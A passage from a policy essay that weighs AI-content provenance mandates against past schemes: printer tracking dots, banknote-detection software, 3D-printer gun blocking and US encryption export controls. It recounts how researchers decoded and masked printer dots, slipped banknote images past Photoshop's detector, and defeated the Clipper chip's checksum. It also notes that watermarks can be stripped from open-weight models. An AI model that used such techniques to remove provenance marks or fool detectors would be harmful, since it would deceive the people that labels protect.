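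Suppose a scanner misses the dot worth 4 in the minute column, so the time reads 6:16. The minute column now has two dots, an even number, so it fails the check. The row worth 4 has also lost a dot and fails. The column and row cross at only one position, so the program restores the dot there and recovers 6:20. It cannot repair errors in several columns or rows, but an examiner can use another copy of the grid elsewhere on the page.

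EFF did not work out every column. ScienceBlogs' *New information about the yellow dots code* (2018) reports that Peter Buck, a researcher in the Netherlands, later found that column 10 records whether the machine printed the page or copied it. Column 15 remained unexplained.

These checks guard against misreading but not forgery. The code has no secret key or digital signature, so anyone who knows the layout can work out a valid grid for any printer and any minute. To incriminate a colleague, they would need only the serial number of the colleague's printer and a way to print dots of the right size.

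### Breaking and masking the codes

EFF showed in October 2005 that it could read the dots from Xerox printers. Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could do so. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* recounts how Schoen worked with an intern and two volunteers to compare test pages that supporters had sent in. Andrew Huang, who also worked on the project, wrote on his website, Bunnie Studios, that he had printed pages about a minute apart on two DocuColor 12 machines and sorted the scans by the serial number shown on each machine's front panel. With pages like these, researchers can infer that dots that stay the same on one machine identify it, and that dots that change from minute to minute record the time.

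Yellow dots barely show against white paper but look black under blue light, so a cheap blue LED torch and a magnifying glass are enough to see them. An ordinary colour scanner also works if the user keeps only the blue channel of the image.

Decoding one manufacturer's pattern did not make all the others readable. Schoen found in 2007 that Dell's pattern was the Xerox pattern rotated 90 degrees, but Canon's looked chaotic and nobody outside the industry could read it. Forensic examiners had sorted the patterns into 13 classes by 2001. Van Beusekom and colleagues automated part of that work, measuring the pattern's vertical spacing correctly on 61 of 67 test pages. Their method identifies a class of printer, not an individual machine.

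The broadest study, *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018), came from the Technical University of Dresden. It describes a general method for extracting the dots and reports a previously unknown pattern. The sample was 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). Anzuoni reports that the team's software could detect and decode four types of pattern across these manufacturers.

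The team also released a free program, *Deda*, which hides a printer's dots by adding more of them. The user prints and scans a calibration page so that the program can work out where that printer places its dots. The program then adds a mask of extra yellow dots to the document before printing. The printer still adds its code, but the code can no longer be picked out from the extra dots. A separate command deletes dots from scanned pages, though the developers say only that it "(mostly)" works.

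Each printer needs its own mask, and the developers advise checking the result under a microscope. Anzuoni, who runs a small press, found the masking function easy to use. But the program detected no dots on pages from two Xerox printers, although an ultraviolet lamp showed dots on the page from one of them, a DocuColor. If the program cannot detect a printer's dots, the mask is unlikely to cover them. Masking also does not protect against codes that take another form. EFF obtained documents describing a later generation of marks that slightly rearrange the dots of the printed image instead of adding new ones.

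*Deda* can also create dots or copy another printer's pattern into a document, so the same package that lets whistleblowers remove tracking dots also lets anyone forge them.

### Railway tickets, a leaked report and Pokémon cards

The public learned of the scheme in October 2004, when a Dutch journalist reported that the railway police were using printer codes to investigate a gang suspected of forging tickets, rather than banknotes, on a large scale. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* quotes a police spokesman who said the method had "proven to be successful in the past" but would give no details. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the government to name the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy.

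The best-known case involves Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who in 2017 mailed a classified report on Russian hacking to the news site The Intercept. The FBI's account of the investigation relies on evidence other than the yellow dots, though many people believe the dots exposed her.

The Intercept sent the NSA a copy of the report to check that it was genuine. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an affidavit by the FBI agent on the case, states that creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. Of the six, only Winner had been in email contact with the news site from her desk computer. When Garrick spoke to her on 3 June, she admitted printing and mailing it. *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) adds that she had searched for the report and printed it on 9 May,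 and that the envelope had a postmark from Augusta, Georgia, where she lived. Neither document mentions tracking dots in its account of how investigators identified her.

The theory about the dots came from outside the investigation. On 5 June the security researcher Robert Graham decoded the dots on the pages that The Intercept had published. In Errata Security's *How The Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017), he argued that the NSA could match the time and serial number against its log of print jobs. The NSA could have done so, but an agency that logs print jobs can look up who printed a document without the dots, and the affidavit describes a search of that kind. emptywheel's *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret* does not doubt that investigators used the dots for confirmation, but notes that nothing in the official record states this. TU Dresden's statement that Winner was "reportedly"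 identified and convicted through the dots goes further than the evidence.

Winner pleaded guilty and received a sentence of five years and three months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*. Her case is poor evidence that the dots catch leakers, but it shows that publishing a colour scan can reveal when and on which machine someone printed the original, a serious danger to sources whose employers keep less thorough logs.

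In the Pokémon case, by contrast, the dots clearly mattered. In 2024, hundreds of cards came up for auction as prototypes from the game's creation in the 1990s. The grading company CGC had authenticated them, and Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes* (2025) reports prices from $1,000 to more than $200,000. In January 2025, a collector known as pfm, who owned some of the cards, examined high-resolution images of them and found yellow dots in the DocuColor pattern. In *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*, pfm showed that the year column encoded 24 in binary and that the same serial number recurred on many cards. Cardlines decoded the full date on one card as 29 June 2024.

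A printer's clock can be wrong, and people can forge dots, but a seller has no reason to add a date that contradicts the cards' claimed age. CGC opened an investigation and, according to cllct's *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation*, recalled more than 1,500 cards. Some of the cards were black and white and carried no dots, so pfm classed them as inconclusive.

The collectors wanted to know when an object had been made, not who owned the printer, and they could find out because EFF had published the code. This is the closest the dots have come to the purpose of an AI label, which is to tell people something true about what they are looking at. The case also shows that a mark can stay useful long after its code becomes public. Nearly two decades after EFF published the code, someone printed cards on a machine that added the dots, and those cards later sold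 as relics of the 1990s.

### What nobody has counted

None of this shows how many counterfeiters the dots have helped to catch. The Dutch police described successes but did not say what they were. Anzuoni cites a 1998 report in which SSG-2 called the tracing system a success, but SSG-2 helped to run the system and so is not an independent judge of it. ScienceBlogs observed in 2018 that no manufacturer or state authority had published substantial information about the codes.

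EFF sent freedom-of-information requests about the tracking dots to ten US agencies, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008. Most manufacturers declined to comment when the Dresden researchers approached them. One referred the researchers to Germany's central bank and the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, but neither could explain the scheme.

Even a full list of convictions would not be enough to measure the dots' effect on forgery. Many of the same machines also block the copying of banknotes, so either measure could explain a fall in amateur forgery. Before 2004 the dots could help police find people who had already printed something, but they can have deterred very few, because the authorities kept them secret.

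### The claim that police used the dots only against counterfeiters

In 2005 a Secret Service spokesman defended the dots to The Washington Post as "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting. If that were their only use, the intrusion would be small. Police would look up a printer's owner only when they already had a forged note, and they would not read the dots on anyone else's pages.

Critics replied that nothing limited the authorities to that purpose. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, warned that the codes made it easier for governments to find dissenters, and pointed to the makers of underground pamphlets in the Soviet Union, who relied on the anonymity of paper. A lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said that manufacturers should at least tell their customers about the codes. According to Anzuoni, the EU's justice commissioner wrote in 2008 that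 such tracking might violate the right to privacy.

The European record supports the critics on one point. Tracking dots were originally justified as a way to protect the currency, but police moved beyond that purpose without any public decision. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, the EU's police agency, Europol, was building a register of traceable copiers by 2000, and in 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a central database that would include personal data about people linked to its cases. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. Many of those documents may also have been forgeries, as the Dutch train tickets allegedly were, so police could still say that they were fighting counterfeiting in a broad sense.

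No documented case involves a government using the dots to find a dissident or, as far as the record shows, a whistleblower. This is weak reassurance, because a secret method leaves few traces in court papers. Schoen mentions one person whom the Secret Service visited after the person asked how to turn the tracking off. The incident prompted a campaign at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and thousands of people complained to printer companies, but the companies kept printing the dots.

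### Where the comparison with AI marks holds

The printer scheme needed the cooperation of unusually few companies. EDRi notes that many brands of printer contain print engines from a handful of manufacturers, such as Toshiba, Canon and Ricoh. Persuading those manufacturers was enough to mark the output of millions of people, including owners of the cheapest models. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* quotes Schoen as saying he had seen the dots on Dell printers that cost $299.

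Hosted AI services offer a similar point of control, and their providers also want to keep selling in large markets. The printer record suggests governments can get firms like these to mark nearly everything, even without a statute. It also suggests the marks can last without being secret, since manufacturers kept the dots after EFF exposed them and customers protested.

The comparison with printers does not hold for open-weight models. A printer adds its dots in firmware, the software built into the device, or in specialised circuits. Schoen thought that researchers might be able to alter the firmware but that circuits would be much harder, and PC World warned owners that trying to remove the dots would probably just break the printer. The user of an open-weight image model may need to delete only one line of code. Users can also download a model that someone else has already changed to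 leave its output unmarked, whereas the dots have to be disabled on each printer separately, and even *Deda* requires a separate calibration for each machine.

Even the printer scheme could be avoided. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* records no visible dots from any Oki or Samsung model EFF tested, though EFF warns that those machines may mark pages in some other way. As far as EFF knows, inkjet printers do not deliberately encode their serial numbers. Counterfeiters did use inkjets, and van Beusekom and colleagues cite a 2004 forensic study of fake banknotes made on all-in-one models. An unmarked alternative was therefore on sale in ordinary shops throughout, much as unmarked open-weight models are now freely available alongside marked services.

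Secrecy probably made that gap less important, because a forger who has never heard of the dots has no reason to choose an inkjet to avoid them. AI mandates cannot rely on secrecy, because the EU requires providers to offer a way to detect their marks. Anyone who wants to deceive people will therefore know that marks exist and can test whether they have removed them. The Pokémon case suggests that public marks will still catch people who are careless or badly informed, but it offers no evidence about forgers who had read EFF's guide and printed in black and white.

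### From anonymous marks to identifying ones

A printer's dots identify a device, whereas many AI marks need only show that a machine generated the content. If a mark shows that a passage went through Claude, any Claude user could still be the author. The European Commission's instruction not to process information about the creator is an important restraint that had no equivalent in the printer scheme.

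The restraint is easier to reverse than it may appear, because the dots also contain only a number, which a separate sales record connects to a person. Even without knowing whose printer it was, the Pokémon collectors could tell that many cards came from the same one. If an image generator gave each account a constant number, anyone able to read the mark could likewise link a person's anonymous posts, and anyone who learned who made one of them would know who made them all.

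Farid noted that image watermarks can hold such a number, and a provider could add it by changing the software on its own servers. The pictures would look the same, and the public detector could still report only that AI had made them. The provider could also leave the watermark unchanged and store a fingerprint of each output with the account that requested it. California's image identifiers and China's logs of unlabelled output already provide part of what is needed to trace an output to an account.

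The anonymity of an AI mark therefore depends mostly on rules about what providers may embed and record, and on whether someone can check that they comply. Outsiders can inspect signed metadata, but they cannot read a watermark's contents without the key. EFF did not read the printer dots until 2005, even though they were visible under a cheap torch. Checking that a hosted service has kept its marks anonymous would require access to its marking software and logs.

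Open-weight models give their users more protection from this kind of tracing. A mark trained into published weights is the same in every copy, so it cannot identify a user unless the developer gives each person a different version. Someone who runs the model at home also has no account for a provider to log. If a government later turned anonymous marks into identifying ones, the change would mainly expose people who use hosted services, including law-abiding people with good reason to hide their identity from an employer. Forgers who already ran models on their own computers would be largely unaffected.

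## The record of machines that refuse to copy banknotes

Many of the colour copiers that print tracking dots also will not copy banknotes. The central bank puts a mark on the note, and copiers, scanners and image editors have to recognise it and stop. The mark is meant to prevent people from copying banknotes, and its success depends on the companies that make these products.

### Five circles and a secret program

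Banknote designers first relied on fine lines that turn into visible interference patterns in a low-resolution copy. Murdoch (2006) explains in *Software detection of banknote images* that this stopped working once copiers became sharp enough, so manufacturers built in a check for a pattern called the EURion constellation. Central banks had begun printing it on notes in about 1996 without announcing it. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found the pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes.

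The pattern consists of five circles, each about a millimetre across and usually yellow, green or orange, in a fixed arrangement. Designers often disguise it. On one £20 note the circles are the heads of musical notes, and on the US $20 note they are the zeros in a scatter of small yellow "20"s. According to Kuhn's explanation, which Murdoch reproduced in a 2004 talk, the copier takes the blue channel of the scan, where the circles stand out, and scores each part of the image for its resemblance to a circle of the right size. It then checks whether any five of the circles it has found form the pattern.

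Tests on one photocopier showed that the pattern was necessary and sufficient to block a copy. Because the pattern contains no secret, anyone can add it to their own documents. It appeared on some settlement cheques that customers of a US health insurer received in December 2025.

Counterfeiting with home computers needed a different defence, and in May 2000 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten large economies authorised work on one. The task went to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, originally called SSG-2, the name of the group that had negotiated the tracking dots. The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which the governors made public in March 2004. The Bank for International Settlements announcement *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* reports that several leading hardware and software manufacturers had adopted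 it voluntarily.

By May 2004, Murdoch's list of adopters included Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. Digimarc, a watermarking company, had written the detection code for the central banks. Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, said that including the code was optional and that they had no access to its source or details of how it worked.

### What the tests on Photoshop found

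Murdoch could not read the algorithm either, so he fed the software altered images and recorded which ones it refused. He and the security researcher Ben Laurie presented further details at a hackers' congress that December. In *Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, Murdoch and Laurie (2004) wrote that computers had become the largest threat to documents that rely on optical security features.

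The software opened a test image taken from a £10 note, even though the image contained every EURion pattern known on that note. It refused a version with one more column of pixels on the right, even after Murdoch had blanked out the EURion circles. The software was therefore detecting something else, probably a Digimarc watermark in the note's design. In a scan of a £20 note measuring 3,524 by 1,906 pixels, a 319-pixel square from one place on the note, about 1.5% of the scan, was enough to trigger a refusal.

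Modest changes to an image could still defeat the software. A section of the £20 note passed once Murdoch shrank it to 80% of its size or rotated it by about 11 degrees. Other people reported that an image of two notes side by side might also get through. Murdoch thought it would be comparatively easy to patch a program so that it never called the detector. The magazine Wired called Photoshop's check "little more than a speed bump", as quoted in The E-Sylum's *Cyber Counterfeit Detector* (2004).

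Murdoch never managed to make the software reject something that was not a banknote. Adobe had insisted on avoiding such errors and turned down earlier versions from the central banks because they raised too many false alarms. Adobe loses nothing when the software misses a banknote, but a designer who cannot open a legitimate picture may complain or buy another product. Since adoption was voluntary, Adobe could hold out for a detector that suited its customers.

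Coverage was also patchy. A collector who wrote to The E-Sylum tested the banknotes he had at home and found that Photoshop recognised the new US $20 note, the €10 and €20 notes, three Canadian notes and the English £20. It did not recognise the old $20 or his $1, $10, $50 and $100 notes. Central banks cannot add a mark to notes already in circulation, so a forger could copy an older design that shops still accepted.

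### Europe's plan for compulsory detection

The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted more than voluntary adoption. It raised the matter in a July 1998 recommendation, and in its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 20 December 2000* (2001) it noted that compulsory devices in colour copiers were "still under consideration". In *Veiligheidsnormen voor beeldbewerking bij scans van bankbiljetten* (2004), Schmid, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether it would make the new software mechanism a mandatory standard.

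The ECB's *Euro banknotes* (August 2004) reported a public consultation on an EU law that would require makers and importers of computer hardware and software to build in the central banks' modules. EDRi's *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software* (2004) cited a newspaper report that officials would draft the legislation by the end of the year.

The plan seems never to have become law. A year later, in *The euro banknotes* (2005), the ECB named three principal defences against counterfeits: security features on the notes, public education and good police work. Its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 7 November 2025* (2025) describes deterrence systems as technologies that the central banks' group "supports and uses", and mentions no legal duty to install them. The voluntary scheme has lasted, and Digimarc's agreement with the central banks runs until the end of 2029.

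A mandate would have been hard to apply to open-source software. The central banks supplied their detector as a closed module because secrecy was part of its protection. The source code of GIMP, a free image editor, is public, so a user who did not want the detector could have built a copy without it.

### Counterfeiting before and after

Counterfeit euro notes have become rarer relative to genuine ones since 2004, which at first sight looks like a success. The ECB (2005) counted about 594,000 counterfeits in 2004, when some 9 billion genuine notes were in circulation, or roughly 66 per million. The ECB's *Annual Report 2007* gives about 566,000 for 2007 against an average of more than 11 billion genuine notes, or about 50 per million. By 2023 the rate was 16 per million, up from 12 in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes detected remains very low* (2024).

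These figures cannot show how much of the fall was caused by machines that refuse to copy banknotes. Euro notes have carried the EURion pattern since their launch in 2002, so there is no earlier period in which copiers accepted them to compare with. The monthly count of fakes levelled off in October 2003, five months before the central banks announced their software, when few people can have owned a program that contained it. The European Commission later recorded peaks in 2009–2010 and in the second half of 2011, when the software had long been in use.

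Other defences changed over the same years. From 2004 the ECB tightened the rules on how banks check notes before paying them out again, and in 2013 it began introducing a second series of notes with better security features. A comparison in any country would have the same problem, because a central bank can add a copying mark only by issuing a new design, and new designs usually include other new protections.

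Meanwhile the equipment was improving. The US National Academies expected new digital imaging tools to let casual counterfeiters do within five years what only specialists could do before. If so, the blocking software could have helped even if the number of fakes stayed steady, since the number might have risen without it.

Testing whether forgers moved to equipment that doesn't detect banknotes would require yearly figures for the share of fakes made by offset press, copier and inkjet printer, from before and after the controls arrived. The ECB instead broke down its published totals for 2004 and 2007 by denomination, with €50 notes making up nearly half the fakes in both years.

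Plenty of evidence shows that professional forgers stayed in business. In March 2005 police in Spain dismantled two illegal print shops, seized counterfeits with a face value of about €2.5 million and arrested 27 people. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on an EU initiative* (2012) cites Interpol's finding that organised groups were involved in most currency counterfeiting. By 2025 the ECB was worried about high-quality fakes and security features for sale on the darknet, and about production in Türkiye and China. But organised forgers had print shops before Photoshop blocked images of banknotes, so their survival shows that the control was aimed mainly at amateurs, not that it drove anyone to use professional forgers.

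Amateurs had little need to move to a printing press, because they could keep an older version of Photoshop, use a program without the module or apply one of the tricks that Murdoch described. The software's most plausible benefit is that it stopped people who tried a home scanner on impulse and gave up at the first error message. Such people don't appear in the central banks' totals or the police reports.

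### Three-dimensional printers and gun parts

Two US states have now passed laws that apply the same idea to guns, starting with New York in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the intended software would compare every design sent to a 3D printer with a digital library of firearm parts and reject anything similar. An expert group must first develop standards. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the group decides that blocking is not yet feasible. Tom's Hardware's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* (2026) notes a similar proposal in Washington state, HB 2321.

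California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September 2026 in a much weaker form than its sponsors first proposed. The earlier version set fixed deadlines, limited sales to printers on a state list and made it a crime to disable the blocking software. The California Senate's analysis of that version, *AB 2047*, shows that the crime applied to people who intended to make firearms. EFF nevertheless argued that it would in effect criminalise open-source printer firmware.

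The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), contains neither the list nor the crime. From July 2027 at the latest, California's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to set minimum performance standards. A year after that, nobody may sell a printer in the state that does not meet them. If ASTM published in time for a check on 1 July 2027 and the department took its full two years, the sales ban would start in mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never take effect.

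That outcome is quite possible. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, a trade-press report from August 2026, found that ASTM had no standard of this kind. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites 3D-printing professionals who say the technology does not exist and cannot be built. EFF, usually a very different campaigner, also says that blocking "will never work for its intended purpose". Supporters such as Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group, reply that the law covers future sales and gives manufacturers time to adapt.

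The critics have a good technical case. A gun designer has no reason to put a recognisable mark in a file, so the printer has to detect gun parts by their shape. People can alter the shape, or print a part in pieces and glue them together. Tubes, brackets and springs for harmless machines may also resemble gun parts, and a detector loose enough to catch altered designs will probably block many of these harmless parts too.

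Open firmware also lets owners remove the check, however accurate it is, by replacing the software that runs the printer. AB 2047 as enacted regulates sales and does not forbid this, though making an unlawful gun remains a crime. A ban would have let prosecutors charge people for replacing the software, but it would not have made the replacement harder. As with banknote software, the control would work best against people who use a machine as sold.

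### A duty on the devices that read content

AI content is harder to recognise than a banknote or a gun part. A central bank gives every note in a series the same design, and a forger needs a faithful copy, which tends to include the mark that copiers detect. Gun parts vary more, but they still have to fit together and fire. A faked photograph, a cloned voice and a school essay have nothing in common except that software produced them. A phone or social platform can identify them reliably only if the generator has added a mark, and people who use open-weight models can avoid the mark.

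The useful parallel is therefore with rules that require platforms or devices to check for marks, such as the Californian and Chinese rules for platforms or Dennett's proposal that phones and televisions show warnings. The tests on Photoshop suggest two difficulties for such rules. First, platforms, like Adobe, will want very few false alarms, because a false label can harm an honest photographer, but a detector set to avoid them will miss more altered copies. Second, attackers can use the detector to test their forgeries. Murdoch needed only an ordinary copy of Photoshop to discover which changes got an image past its detector, and a forger could learn as much by uploading test pictures to a platform that displays labels.

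A labelling duty should be easier to sustain in one respect, though. Photoshop's banknote check and a printer's gun check restrict the device's owner, who can remove them. A label on a social media post helps the viewer, who has no reason to switch it off. Someone who wants to deceive viewers controls only the file, so they have to avoid or remove the mark before posting it.

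## The record of cryptography export controls

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike printers and photocopiers, which are physical products from a few manufacturers, it can be written by one skilled programmer and copied for free. The United States nevertheless tried for decades to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption by requiring a licence to export it. Of the older controls, this one is the most similar to an attempt to restrict open-weight models.

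### Encryption as a munition

The State Department originally kept nearly all encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*, exporters had to register and apply for licences, and the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications. Courts could not review the department's decision that a product was a munition. The law also did not require officials to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

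Under the controls, "export" included showing encryption software to a foreigner inside the United States, so a researcher could in principle break the law by discussing new work at a conference in California. No law restricted the encryption Americans used at home.

For commercial products, the main test was key length. The State Department generally let companies export software with 40-bit keys. It allowed some exports of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit cipher, to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

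At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) made clear that the transfer did not free any product from control. The matching Commerce rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), still required a licence for every destination except Canada unless a product qualified for an exception. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify after a review of about seven days.

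A company could also export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop "key recovery", a feature that lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The company had to show progress every six months to renew this permission. Products that already had the feature could use keys of any length. The government was using export licences to get companies to redesign their products.

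President Clinton's order also set aside the usual procedures for lifting a control when foreign companies sell comparable goods. He had determined that exports could cause harm even when such goods were available, and that the government could not discuss the foreign products publicly without exposing secrets. Outsiders therefore had no official evidence to test the assumption on which the whole policy depended.

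### The arithmetic of 40, 56 and 128 bits

A key is a string of binary digits, and each added digit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no flaw that allows a shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Public contests in 1997 and 1998 measured how long this took.

On 28 January 1997 the encryption company RSA Data Security published a set of encrypted messages and offered prizes for breaking them. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg 1997) announced that Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, had found the key to the message with 40-bit encryption in just under three and a half hours. He used about 250 idle university computers, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. Trying all 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys would have taken 11 hours, so he was somewhat lucky to find the right one after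 about a third of them.

A student in Switzerland used 3,500 computers to find a 48-bit key on 10 February, according to an RSA press release forwarded by Farber (1997) in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data*. In October, The New York Times (1997) reported that volunteers had found a 56-bit key for the same cipher, RSA's RC5, after about 250 days. The newspaper considered a 56-bit key strong enough to protect a company's quarterly earnings for a day, but not the formula for Coca-Cola.

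That estimate soon looked generous. In July 1998 EFF revealed a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and tried 88 billion DES keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The previous record, 39 days, had taken tens of thousands of computers. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that in January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs cut the time to 22 hours and 15 minutes.

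The table applies the speeds of Goldberg's computers and EFF's machine to all three key lengths. EFF's chips could attack only DES, so the machine's figures for 40 and 128 bits are illustrative.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all at Goldberg's speed | Time to try all at the EFF machine's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years | 9.5 days |
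| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Even a billion of EFF's machines working together would have needed about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. Strong products were therefore far harder to break by trying keys than exportable ones, although adding the extra bits cost the manufacturer almost nothing. A long key does not protect a badly written program, however. In 1995 Goldberg's research group found a major security flaw in Netscape's web browser without a key-cracking contest.

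### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to build government access into a chip before it tied key recovery to export licences. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique key, split between two agencies. Manufacturers could choose whether to use the chip.

At the start of a call, the sending chip transmitted a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call, and a checksum, which is a number computed from the rest of the data. The call's key was encrypted so that only someone with the government's copy of the chip's key could recover it. The receiving chip recomputed the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the result did not match the one sent, so a user could not simply delete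 the field.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, found that the checksum was short enough for a user to generate random fields until one passed. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but investigators would find only meaningless data in the field. The user would get the government's strong cipher without giving the government access. The search was too slow to be convenient for phone calls but more practical for stored messages and email.

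The designers had put the secrets in tamper-resistant hardware, but the user still controlled what the hardware sent to the other side, so Blaze did not have to break the cipher or open the chip. Users of open-weight models have far more control, since they can change the program itself.

Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T sold a telephone security device with the chip, but few private customers bought one. They could get encryption without a government key from other suppliers, and foreign customers had even less reason than Americans to want a product that US agencies could unlock. Blaze's discovery was an embarrassment, but the lack of buyers would probably have ended the project anyway.

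### PGP and the exception for paper

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and the government could not recall them. Federal prosecutors investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, but closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

PGP's supporters also found a legal way to export it, by printing its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a computer builds the program, in books. Volunteers overseas scanned the pages, corrected the errors and built a working program. The Bureau of Export Administration confirmed in its 1996 rule that printed source code was exempt but the same code on a disk or CD-ROM was not. The bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

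The distinction between printed and electronic code affected other people too. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book containing encryption code but refused to let him export the code on a diskette. EFF published the complete design of its DES-breaking machine only on paper because it feared that posting it online could be a crime. Exempting printed code avoided censoring books, but it meant the control relied on the code being troublesome to scan or type in.

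### Foreign suppliers

Foreign customers could get encryption products made outside the United States. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 such products from 35 countries, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers found products through mailing lists, trade magazines and web searches, and judged from those they obtained that foreign and American products were, on average, comparable in quality.

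The American restrictions created business for some foreign companies. London-based Baltimore Technologies sold a product that rerouted web traffic from browsers limited to 40-bit encryption through its own 128-bit encryption. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a US advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software.

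Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against encryption controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. This does not make the count wrong, and anyone could check the product list in the appendix. But the count does not measure how many people used the products, since a specialist program with a few hundred customers counted as much as a popular one. The survey also showed that a fifth of the listed products used the stronger ciphers, but not whether the rest did.

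Foreign firms supplied strong encryption despite the controls, but the 1999 survey could not show how much more people would have had without them. Hoffman and colleagues, who conducted it, recommended further economic research to explain the growth they had found. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) therefore overstates the 1999 results when it describes them as showing that export restrictions did nothing to reduce worldwide availability.

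The 2016 survey concerned a different policy. Officials in the United States and Britain were again proposing to require encryption products to give investigators access, and Schneier and colleagues wanted to know whether users could escape such a rule. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. They called the total a lower bound because they were still finding products when they stopped. They judged quality from marketing material, so their claim that foreign products were as good as American ones is less reliable than the count.

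Suppliers could move as well. Silent Circle, a secure communications company, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. After the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it that year, other programmers continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

Schneier and colleagues argued from this that compulsory access would mostly affect people who had nothing to hide. It would catch criminals who were careless or too lazy to switch, but organised criminals and terrorists would use something else. The argument applies directly to provenance mandates, which also require a feature that some users do not want. Its weak point is assuming that careless criminals would be easy to catch anyway. If most fraudsters use whatever tool is most convenient, a mandate that identifies only the careless ones could still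 be worth having.

### The relaxation of January 2000

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products without requiring exporters to promise key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses, in most cases after a technical review. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Restrictions remained on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

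The rules for published source code were even looser. A programmer could post it without review, as long as users did not have to agree to pay a fee or royalty on products they developed from it. The programmer only had to email the bureau the web address or send a copy by the time of posting. People who later used the code did not have to notify anyone. The bureau also said that posting code on the internet, where anyone could download it, would not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

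This was a large retreat, but the government kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three: reviews before sale, reports after export, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. The government could still supervise companies that sold encryption products and their sales to official customers, but it no longer tried to supervise everyone who downloaded code.

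### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

While the government was loosening the rules, several people challenged them in court under the First Amendment. One was Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline for a decision and no review by a court. The dissenting judge argued that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use the code to protect their messages.

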